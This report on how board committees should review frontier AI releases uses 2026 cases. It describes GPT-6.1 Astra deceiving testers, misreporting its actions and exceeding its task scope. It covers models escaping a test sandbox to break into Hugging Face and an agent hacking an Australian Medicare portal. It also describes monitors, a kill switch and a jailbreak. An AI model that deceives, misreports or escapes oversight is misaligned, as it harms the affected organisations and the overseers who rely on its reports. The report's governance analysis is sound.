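A full release needs the strongest evidence, because anyone who opens an account can use all of the model's capabilities. The safeguards have to hold against the most dangerous customer the company is likely to get. OpenAI didn't try to show that its safeguards would do this for Astra's hacking ability, and limited advanced cyber work to vetted users.

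With limited access, the company picks the customers, so it has to show that it vets them well and that their accounts are hard to steal. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for advanced security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks, and each extension is in effect a new release decision. Limited access also does little to prevent misaligned actions, since a model can exceed its authority even when the customer is honest and well vetted.

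A conditional release works only if someone can check whether the company is meeting the conditions. For Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor on all external work that uses tools. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops. A condition such as "No new customers until the monitor catches 95% of planted cases" would be much better than "Keep the monitor under review", because it sets a definite threshold to check.

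A delay can end on a set date, which is easier to plan around, but the problem may remain when that date arrives. A delay can also last until the company has fixed the problem. When OpenAI held up training in August, for example, Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

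Cancellation means abandoning a version of a model. The company may still keep the weights, train them further or let employees use the model, so the committee also has to decide what happens to it inside the company.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went through several of these decisions with Astra in less than two months.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, straight after the Hugging Face attack |
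| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and paused internal Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
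| 3 September | Began the release |

OpenAI made two separate pauses in August. It paused some reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's, because of the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra. It paused internal work with Astra because of the model's own test results. OpenAI explained that the run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so the September release didn't depend on it.

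OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in steps, first to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A gap of a few days gives a company a chance to catch an obvious fault, but it is too short to learn much about rare ones.

OpenAI had 27 days between its first public warning and the launch, and used them to strengthen and test the safeguards. On 1 September it declared the safeguards sufficient while it was still running a new round of automated attacks on them. The declaration may have been right, but OpenAI made it before it had all the evidence.

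It is hard to find out who made these decisions. The posts of 7 and 18 August list only "OpenAI" as the author, and the post of 1 September uses "we". Glaese and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, spoke to the press about the August measures, but neither claimed in the published remarks to have ordered them. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership must have approved the release. None of the three posts mentions the board's Safety and Security Committee. The press account reporting that the committee has the final say over releases such as Astra doesn't describe a meeting or a vote.

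### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking with the user. In some cases it used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

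GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on earlier models in one respect, as it was less prone to stopping before it had finished a task. OpenAI calls this habit "laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that there is a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

Suppose an agent has to update a customer's record and finds the database locked. A persistent agent looks for another way in instead of giving up, perhaps by asking the administrator or by using a colleague's password. Training that rewards finishing the task can encourage both unless it also penalises using the password. Customers would notice the extra persistence immediately, but they might not learn about the password until something went wrong, and they might never learn about it if the agent also misreported what it did. GPT-6.1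 Astra's two faults were therefore worse together than either would have been alone.

Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but gave no failure rates in the published remarks. Outsiders can't tell how far it fell short, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same test.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI cancelled or delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the model was scrapped, but adds that the company would investigate the cause of the problems and use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which draws on Reuters. By November, OpenAI was citing Astra as an example of holding back a model "when we need more time to meet our safety standards", which sounds more like a delay.

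A committee should expect to see more testing after a model is cancelled than after it is delayed. After a delay, management might repeat only the tests that the model failed. A successor to a cancelled model should go through the full review, because training that fixes one fault can cause another. OpenAI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more evaluation awareness than the released Astra. OpenAI's directors would need to know whether the new training had made the model more honest or only better at passing the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed.

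Jain is on record explaining the decision, but not making it. The press accounts mention no role for the board. Kolter stated under oath that the committee had twice asked for a delay, but he did so in May, before OpenAI had announced concerns about either model, so his statement doesn't show whether the committee was involved in this decision.

### The Hugging Face attack

A committee that reviews only launches would have had no chance to prevent OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026. In July, the company was testing the hacking ability of the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed model still in development. The test environment was supposed to be closed off from the internet. *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, an article in the Russian news magazine Профиль, reports that some of the tasks were deliberately impossible.

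The models found flaws in OpenAI's systems and used them to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for data that would help with the tasks. They gained access to a limited set of data and several accounts. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI took responsibility some days later.

The unnamed model had not yet come up for release. Sol had, but its release safeguards were not in place during this test. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, customers using Sol had better protection than OpenAI's own testers.

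OpenAI had already been monitoring some internal work. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had focused on employees' use of frontier models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored all other runs in which a model could use tools.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that the company gave to a limited group of employees for everyday use. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and gave users more control before restoring limited access. The case is a good reason to start with a small group, but the employees in that group, and anyone their agents can reach, are exposed to the failures.

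### Decisions before release

Internal deployment deserves a separate decision because it may be when a model gains the most freedom. During training, OpenAI tries to keep a model off the live internet. Once employees start using it, they can give it access to more of the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to IThome, a Chinese technology site. The company then relies less on isolating the model and more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. The model may have been working inside the company's systems for weeks before a public launch adds far more users.

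OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During research, it isolates the model behind several layers of barriers and has its strongest models try to break through them. It requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, it extended this requirement to all work with tools.

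When the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Before the July attack, staff saw warning signs but advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. Under the new rule, doubt alone would be a reason to stop. IThome reports that OpenAI has also built a control room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

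OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying the records of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped their environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after the incident and knew what kind of behaviour it had to catch.

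An incident on 20 September is better evidence because it was unplanned. A model in training used a mistake in the network's settings to reach the internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The monitoring worked, but the barrier it backed up had failed two months after OpenAI started rebuilding it.

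A board committee can't take part in a decision that staff have 30 minutes to make, but it can approve the rule beforehand and check later whether staff followed it. A committee does have time to consider whether to resume training after 11 days, though it isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's committee considered this in September.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's September proposal of safety cases for training would move some of these decisions earlier, into the training run. The argument for continuing a run would be based on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, set limits on evaluation awareness that can block further training if exceeded, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. They should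 also test the run's barriers by using its checkpoints to attack them.

The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, so a company could follow all of it and still have no safety case for giving the finished model to its employees. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases more broadly, to decisions about developing and deploying a system, including internal deployment.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system in a given context. A safety case for a training run is difficult to write because the system doesn't exist yet when the run begins, and the developer can only estimate what it will be able to do. The argument therefore has to rely mostly on containment and monitoring, and it needs to specify when it stops being valid. If OpenAI had written such a safety case in early September,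 it would probably have included a claim that the model could not reach the internet. The incident on 20 September would have disproved that claim, and the run should have stopped until someone had written a new argument.

The most useful part of such a document for a committee would be the list of results that would end the run. Management could agree to that list before anyone had worked on the model for months or promised it to customers.

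### Schedule pressure

A fixed launch date can reduce testing without anyone deciding to test less. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. By April 2025, critics were accusing the company of lowering its standards to release models faster and of publishing its safety reports late, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

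OpenAI gave Astra much more time than that and delayed parts of its development and release. Even so, Apollo and AISI were short of time, and AISI published its finished supply-chain result only after the launch. Waiting for that result might not have changed the decision, since OpenAI already had AISI's earlier results. But directors who approve a release while an outside evaluator is still working should at least know what they would gain by waiting and how long the evaluation would take to finish.

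The pace of releases adds to the pressure. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) calls this "breakneck speed". A part-time committee would have had a new file to read every few weeks while following up on the conditions it had set for the last one. Setting a minimum testing period before management chooses a launch date would help, because any delay in testing would then delay the launch too.

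### Clauses about competitors

Several developers' safety rules take competition into account. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

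In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training. Under the old policy, as Semafor describes it, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses. One executive argued that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The change was significant because METR had found conditions for halting development and deployment in all three safety policies it compared in an early version of its study.

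There is a reasonable case for both changes. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the most capable models will come from companies that take fewer precautions, and the careful developer will have less influence over the industry and fewer frontier models to study. Extra safeguards may also achieve little against an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere. A pledge that requires certainty is almost impossible to keep, since nobody can be certain that a frontier model is safe. A company under pressure will be tempted to reinterpret such a pledge, which may be worse than openly having a weaker rule.

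The argument that attackers can already get the same information elsewhere applies only to misuse. If a rival's agents break into other companies' systems, break-ins by OpenAI's agents are still just as harmful, and they add to the damage. A competitor clause that loosens safeguards against misaligned actions is therefore much harder to defend than one that loosens refusals for information attackers can already get. OpenAI's clause, as the company announced it, doesn't separate the two.

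Even for misuse, the company that would benefit from looser rules decides whether a rival's model is comparable. It has to judge that model from outside, when it already has trouble measuring its own. Anthropic's change raises a different problem. Under a flexible policy, the company may still pause, but no specified result would oblige it to. Instead of checking whether the company broke a binary rule, the committee has to argue each case afresh, usually when a launch is close.

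The events of autumn 2026 are some evidence against the claim that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology site. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. These were short pauses by wealthy companies, and they don't show that either would accept a year's delay.

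OpenAI has cited what it lost by pausing as a reason for common standards. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits and show that their safeguards are sufficient before exceeding each one, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). If every developer had to meet the same standard, a careful company would lose much less by waiting, and competitor clauses would have little purpose.

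The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki has acknowledged that these scores are hard to compare between developers and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. For now, if management tells a committee that a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, the committee would have to ask for evidence about that model that is almost as good as the evidence about its own company's model.

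## Monitoring after release and reopening the decision

A decision to release a model depends on predictions about who will use it and how often its safeguards will fail. After launch, the developer can check those predictions against real use. A monitoring plan describes how the developer will do this and which results would lead it to restrict the model, withdraw it or send the decision back to the committee. Management should write the plan before launch, because it is much easier to agree on reasons for withdrawing a model before millions of people depend on it.

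### What a monitoring plan contains

The plan has to specify what the company measures, how often, and who checks the results. It also needs a threshold that triggers action, someone with the authority to act, a deadline, and a rule for what to report to the committee. The table shows a hypothetical plan for one risk, serious misaligned actions by a model that uses tools.

| Part of the plan | Example |
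|---|---|
| Measure | Serious flags from an automated monitor, in a sample of 10,000 tasks |
| Frequency | Daily |
| Who checks | A safety team that doesn't report to the product's managers |
| Trigger | 12 flags in one day |
| Who can act | The person on duty can switch off a tool; the head of safety can withdraw the model |
| Speed | One hour to switch off a tool, one day to withdraw the model |
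| What reaches the committee | Any withdrawal, the same day; every trigger and the response to it, monthly |

The trigger of 12 serious flags in a day is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. In OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks, Astra received a serious flag in 0.063% of them, about six in 10,000. If flags occur independently, 12 or more would occur in a day by chance about once every five weeks. If the true rate doubled, the chance of reaching the trigger would be about 60% each day, so the company would probably notice within two or three days.

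A company that checked 100,000 tasks a day would do much better. It would expect about 63 flags a day. A trigger set at 90 would almost never go off by chance, and it would nearly always catch a doubling of the flag rate on the first day.

The person on duty needs the authority to act alone. If only the chief executive can switch off a tool, a one-hour deadline is unrealistic at three in the morning. The company should also keep the previous version of the model ready to run, because it will be slower to withdraw a model if it has no replacement to offer customers.

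### Misuse, misaligned actions and ordinary harm

A company can monitor misuse by counting blocked requests, banned accounts and the jailbreaks that outsiders report. These numbers can be hard to interpret, since a fall in blocked requests may mean that fewer people are attacking the model or that attackers have found a way past the classifiers.

To detect misaligned actions, the company has to monitor what the model does with its tools. The monitoring has to be automated and continuous, because an agent can delete data or break into a system in minutes. It should also cover each task from start to finish, since a series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks acceptable.

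A model can also cause ordinary harm without anyone breaking a rule, for example by giving poor medical advice or encouraging someone's bad decision. The evidence comes from complaints, ratings and samples of conversations, and it may take weeks to build up. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unknown faults from users' responses. This should work well when users notice a fault, but it may miss flattery, because users who enjoy it are unlikely to object.

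### Astra's monitor and Control Room

OpenAI monitors customers' use of Astra with a system based on its internal monitor, which alerts staff who can stop the work. The company says this monitoring takes significant computing power. It relies mainly on the model's own alignment for protection and treats monitoring as a second layer.

Because Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, a drop in flags after launch wouldn't prove that Astra is behaving better. The company can test the monitor by regularly planting known cases of misconduct and counting how many it catches.

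On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a tool for stopping models running in its research systems. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how it works. A researcher's job, such as a training experiment, first registers with Control Room and gets an identification number, which it sends with every request to a model. The software running the model checks with Control Room before answering and rejects the request if someone has stopped the job. The researcher's code may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model.

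OpenAI's Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to stop a model because it briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests until it is working again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this applied at first only to research on frontier models, with the rest to follow within days. A monitoring model can also trigger a stop without human approval.

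The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. In the incident of 20 September, up to 18 minutes passed before a person started reviewing the alert. Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has done. If it has planted a program on someone else's server, the program could keep running.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed independent test results, how often it has used the kill switch to stop a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms. A committee could ask for all three, along with the date of the last full drill.

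Control Room doesn't cover the models that customers use. OpenAI already had ways to take those models down, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Every research job in which a model works as an agent must now have an approved safety case, so the committee should also know who approves these safety cases.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

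OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well on the company's standard tests before launch, and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update on the basis of the good scores despite the testers' unease.

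Users' favourable reaction, which OpenAI took as a reason to launch, was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. If people tend to reward flattery, both the training and the trial would have favoured a flattering model.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
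| Friday 25 April | Finished the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as expected, and changed its instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI responded quickly once it recognised the model's sycophancy. It had an older version to go back to, and it could reduce the harm within hours by changing the model's instructions while it prepared the full withdrawal. But it had no measure of sycophancy, so it could not have set a trigger for it, and it found the problem through general monitoring of early use and feedback.

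OpenAI has since committed to treating faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when testers' judgement is the only evidence. It also concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. A committee that hears only about major releases probably wouldn't have heard about this update, because OpenAI expected it to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. The committee could ask to hear about any release, whatever its size, that went ahead over the objections of expert testers.

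### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, but by Friday night nobody could use it. The US Department of Commerce had ordered the suspension on national security grounds, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5.

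At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a government order to cut off foreigners' access to the model. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Willison (2026), who ran a script that kept sending the model a greeting, got his last answer just before 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the order arrived.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) criticizes the order for giving no details of the security concern. The company later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

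Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding. It reports that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If those tests were sound, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. But this is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a commercial interest in selling the model again.

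The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access on its own services the next day. In the meantime, it had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, so a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor still made the product somewhat worse for honest users.

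Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much they add to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. A monitoring plan could use such scores as triggers. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start putting protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity.

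On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question, yet it led to a complete shutdown. A plan therefore has to cover orders from a government that may disagree with the company's assessment. It should name the person who receives such an order and list the groups of customers the company can cut off separately. Anthropic could have kept the model available to Americans if it had been able to identify them.

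### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, but the government didn't hear about it for almost three months. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public product, and because it was internal, a monitoring plan limited to released models would not have covered it.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to Australia's parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, which it used to read parts of internal program files and create a small test file. It also retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the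 agent had seen patient records.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, Australian time | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
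| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal, and found it only because it reviewed billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. The government's systems hadn't detected the breach either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

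The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew about the breach. Its email then went to a public inbox for security tips, where it sat for almost 36 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. A plan can prevent this by requiring someone to phone a senior official at the affected organisation and confirm that the official understands the problem.

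Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies those affected before it fully understands an incident. With its new monitoring of models in training, the company had recently reported another breach to New South Wales within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is only one case. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, so it may find more old breaches.

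The delay also matters for the release of Astra. OpenAI's security team knew about the Medicare breach at least three weeks before the launch on 3 September, but Australia didn't learn of it until a week after the launch. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee in between. The breach may have involved a different model, but it was evidence of how well OpenAI could contain its agents and detect escapes. That evidence was relevant to Astra because the case for releasing it relied partly on monitoring.

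### Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

California, New York and the EU each set a deadline for telling the authorities about a serious incident.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
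| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after learning of the incident or having good reason to believe it happened |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The first report can be incomplete, with updates to follow.

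These deadlines probably didn't apply to the Medicare breach. New York's law was not yet in force, and the EU's rules probably don't cover an unreleased model's break-in on another continent. California's law covers incidents such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Reading files on a statistics portal is unlikely to qualify. If the deadlines had applied and run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 15 August in New York, 17 August in the EU and 27 August in California.

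Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The reporting deadlines apply to telling regulators, so a developer could meet them without telling the organisation whose systems its model had entered. For now, a company's own plan has to cover notifying that organisation.

### When the record changes

The evidence for releasing a model can change even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's change log for the Astra card shows that this happened within a week of launch. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests, and clarified which tests it had built after training the model and how the planted-temptation test related to the Hugging Face attack. It also removed a chart comparing models on one measure and added examples of the model's reasoning. On 22 September,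 it corrected the misconfigured health scores, noted that it had updated some alignment tests, and published Astra's results on the new versions.

The health correction changed some numbers, but OpenAI's argument for releasing a model with Critical hacking ability didn't depend on them. The changes to the alignment section matter more to that argument, even where the results stayed the same, because without the fuller explanation a director might have given "better aligned" too much weight.

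A committee can't meet for every correction. A sensible rule would have management send the committee each change with a note on which part of the original argument it affects, and have the committee reopen the decision if the argument no longer holds without the old figure or claim. The committee would need to keep a copy of the version it reviewed and its own record of the results it relied on.

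### When a new product needs a new review

The committee's original review of Astra assumed a certain way of using the model. OpenAI's always-on agents, dots, run on Astra, but an agent that works all day may be a very different product, even though management could argue that the committee has already reviewed the model.

Serious flags will become more frequent as the number of tasks grows, even if the model doesn't change. At the rate in OpenAI's replay, Astra would receive one serious flag for about every 1,600 tasks. A person who gives it 10 tasks a day would see one roughly every five months, while an agent doing 200 tasks a day would produce one about every eight days. The real rate for dots could be higher or lower, since their tasks will differ from those in the replay.

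The kind of failure can change too. OpenAI found that a long-running model it tried out internally had more opportunities to take unwanted actions because of its persistence. Supervision may also be weaker, since the owner of an always-on agent will often be asleep or busy when it asks for permission. In AISI's test, Astra sometimes treated an automatic reply as approval.

A change to the product needs a new review when it removes something the original safety argument relied on. That could happen if the model gets access to new systems, works for longer without a person checking, reaches a less vetted group of customers or runs with looser safeguards. A new logo or a lower price wouldn't require a review, unless the lower price attracted so many users that the company could no longer investigate all its alerts.

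When a company adds a new model or product to an existing system card, the committee should decide for itself whether its earlier approval still covers the addition. If management decides, the people launching the product determine whether anyone has to review it. For example, OpenAI released a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October as an addendum to Astra's, according to its *Safety* news page. Publishing more documentation doesn't show that a new review took place.

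## The questions a board reviewer should ask, worked through on one release

Merrow 3, its developer, the people who work there and all the figures about the model are invented, so that a single release can include most of the problems a review committee might meet.

The company plans to release Merrow 3 to all its customers on Thursday 11 March. Its review committee of five directors, which can approve or refuse the release, meets on Tuesday 9 March. On Thursday 4 March the directors receive 340 pages: a draft system card, the safeguards report, test appendices, management's summary of an outside evaluation, and a six-page recommendation from the safety advisory group.

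Published guidance for directors helps only a little with such a file. *Questions for Directors to Ask About AI* (Clinton and Kenyon, 2025) suggests asking how competitors are using AI and how fast the company needs to move, which suits a company deciding whether to adopt the technology. EqualAI (2026) is more relevant. It advises boards to check that the company can identify, escalate and mitigate AI risks, and to consider AI used inside the business as well as outside it. But these checks wouldn't help a director interpret a score of 58% against a threshold of 60%.

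Spaceflight and medicine offer better models, because reviewers there also have to judge one product from a thick file by a fixed date.

### Reading 340 pages in a few days

At three minutes a page, the 340-page file would take 17 hours to read. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* describes a "clueless board" that gets "a sanitized two-page update once a quarter". A director who has time to read only the first 90 pages of the file may not be much better informed than that board.

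The director should start by listing on one sheet every claim that must be true for the release to be safe, then find the test behind each claim and note which version staff tested, how many runs they did and who did them. OpenAI made the first step easy for Astra by opening the system card with seven numbered claims.

Tracing claims to their evidence can show that the claims depend on each other. OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol includes flags from a monitor that read Astra's reasoning, even though that reasoning has become harder to monitor. OpenAI then cites the alignment results as its reason for being confident about releasing the model despite this difficulty. Someone who read the two chapters separately could easily miss the connection.

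The director should also look for the rates behind any ratio. In coding tasks designed to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. That fourfold drop could be from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%.

Gaps are the hardest problems to find because the file doesn't mention them. A reviewer can check the file against each test the company promised in its safety framework, and can also ask which dangers nobody looked for. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored near zero on committing to identify previously unknown risks, so a file arranged by familiar risk categories may not cover any others.

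Bafus, Bell and Grasso suggest in *AI in the Boardroom* that AI tools could make directors less dependent on management for information, provided the board protects confidentiality and legal privilege. Such a tool could quickly find every passage that mentions a particular checkpoint, but the directors shouldn't ask Merrow 3 to summarise the case for its own release.

By Sunday night, one director's sheet looks like this:

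| Claim | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Merrow 3 is below the High threshold for cybersecurity, so standard safeguards are enough | It solved 29 of 50 hacking tasks, or 58%, against an indicative threshold of 60% | A margin of error |
| It stays within its authority | No unauthorised action in 400 runs | Runs in which its permissions were unclear |
| The safeguards hold | Staff repaired the one serious jailbreak that testers found | The rate at which it still works |
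| An outside evaluator supports the release | Management's two-page summary | The evaluator's own report |

On Monday 8 March, three days before the launch, a one-page note arrives. Management has kept the launch date but replaced RC2, the checkpoint it was going to release, with a newer one called RC3, because RC2 sometimes stopped before finishing long tasks.

### 1. Which version are we approving, and which results come from it?

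If the tests were run on another version, the answers to all the other questions may be about the wrong model. Management first replies that the change was minor. This reply is weak because it describes how much training staff did, and a small amount of training can change behaviour a lot. A strong answer would list every test in the file beside the version it was run on.

When the directors insist on such a list, they learn that RC3 has had only a few quick automated tests. The 50 hacking tasks, the 400 runs and the test of the repaired jailbreak all used RC2.

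The reviewer can then ask which results management would expect the change to affect. Training that stops a model from giving up could also encourage it to look for ways around a restriction, so the change probably makes the 400 runs the least reliable result.

NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022) covers flights that carry astronauts on privately built spacecraft. NASA freezes the final package two days before the programme's review, and any later update to the unfinished work must go through one office. Under a similar rule, Merrow's file would have been frozen on Sunday, and somebody would have had to justify Monday's change before the directors met.

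### 2. Which thresholds did you set before you saw the results?

A company that chooses its threshold after seeing the score can set it just above that score. "We look at all the evidence in the round" is a weak answer because it is compatible with almost any result. A strong answer is a dated document that states what the company will do at each score. Stelling and colleagues describe these rules as pairs, in which a measure of the safeguards has to reach a set level once a measure of risk reaches its own set level. They also recommend a safety margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

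Merrow's developer does fairly well here. It set the 60% threshold in October and specified the stricter safeguards that would apply above it, though it allowed no margin.

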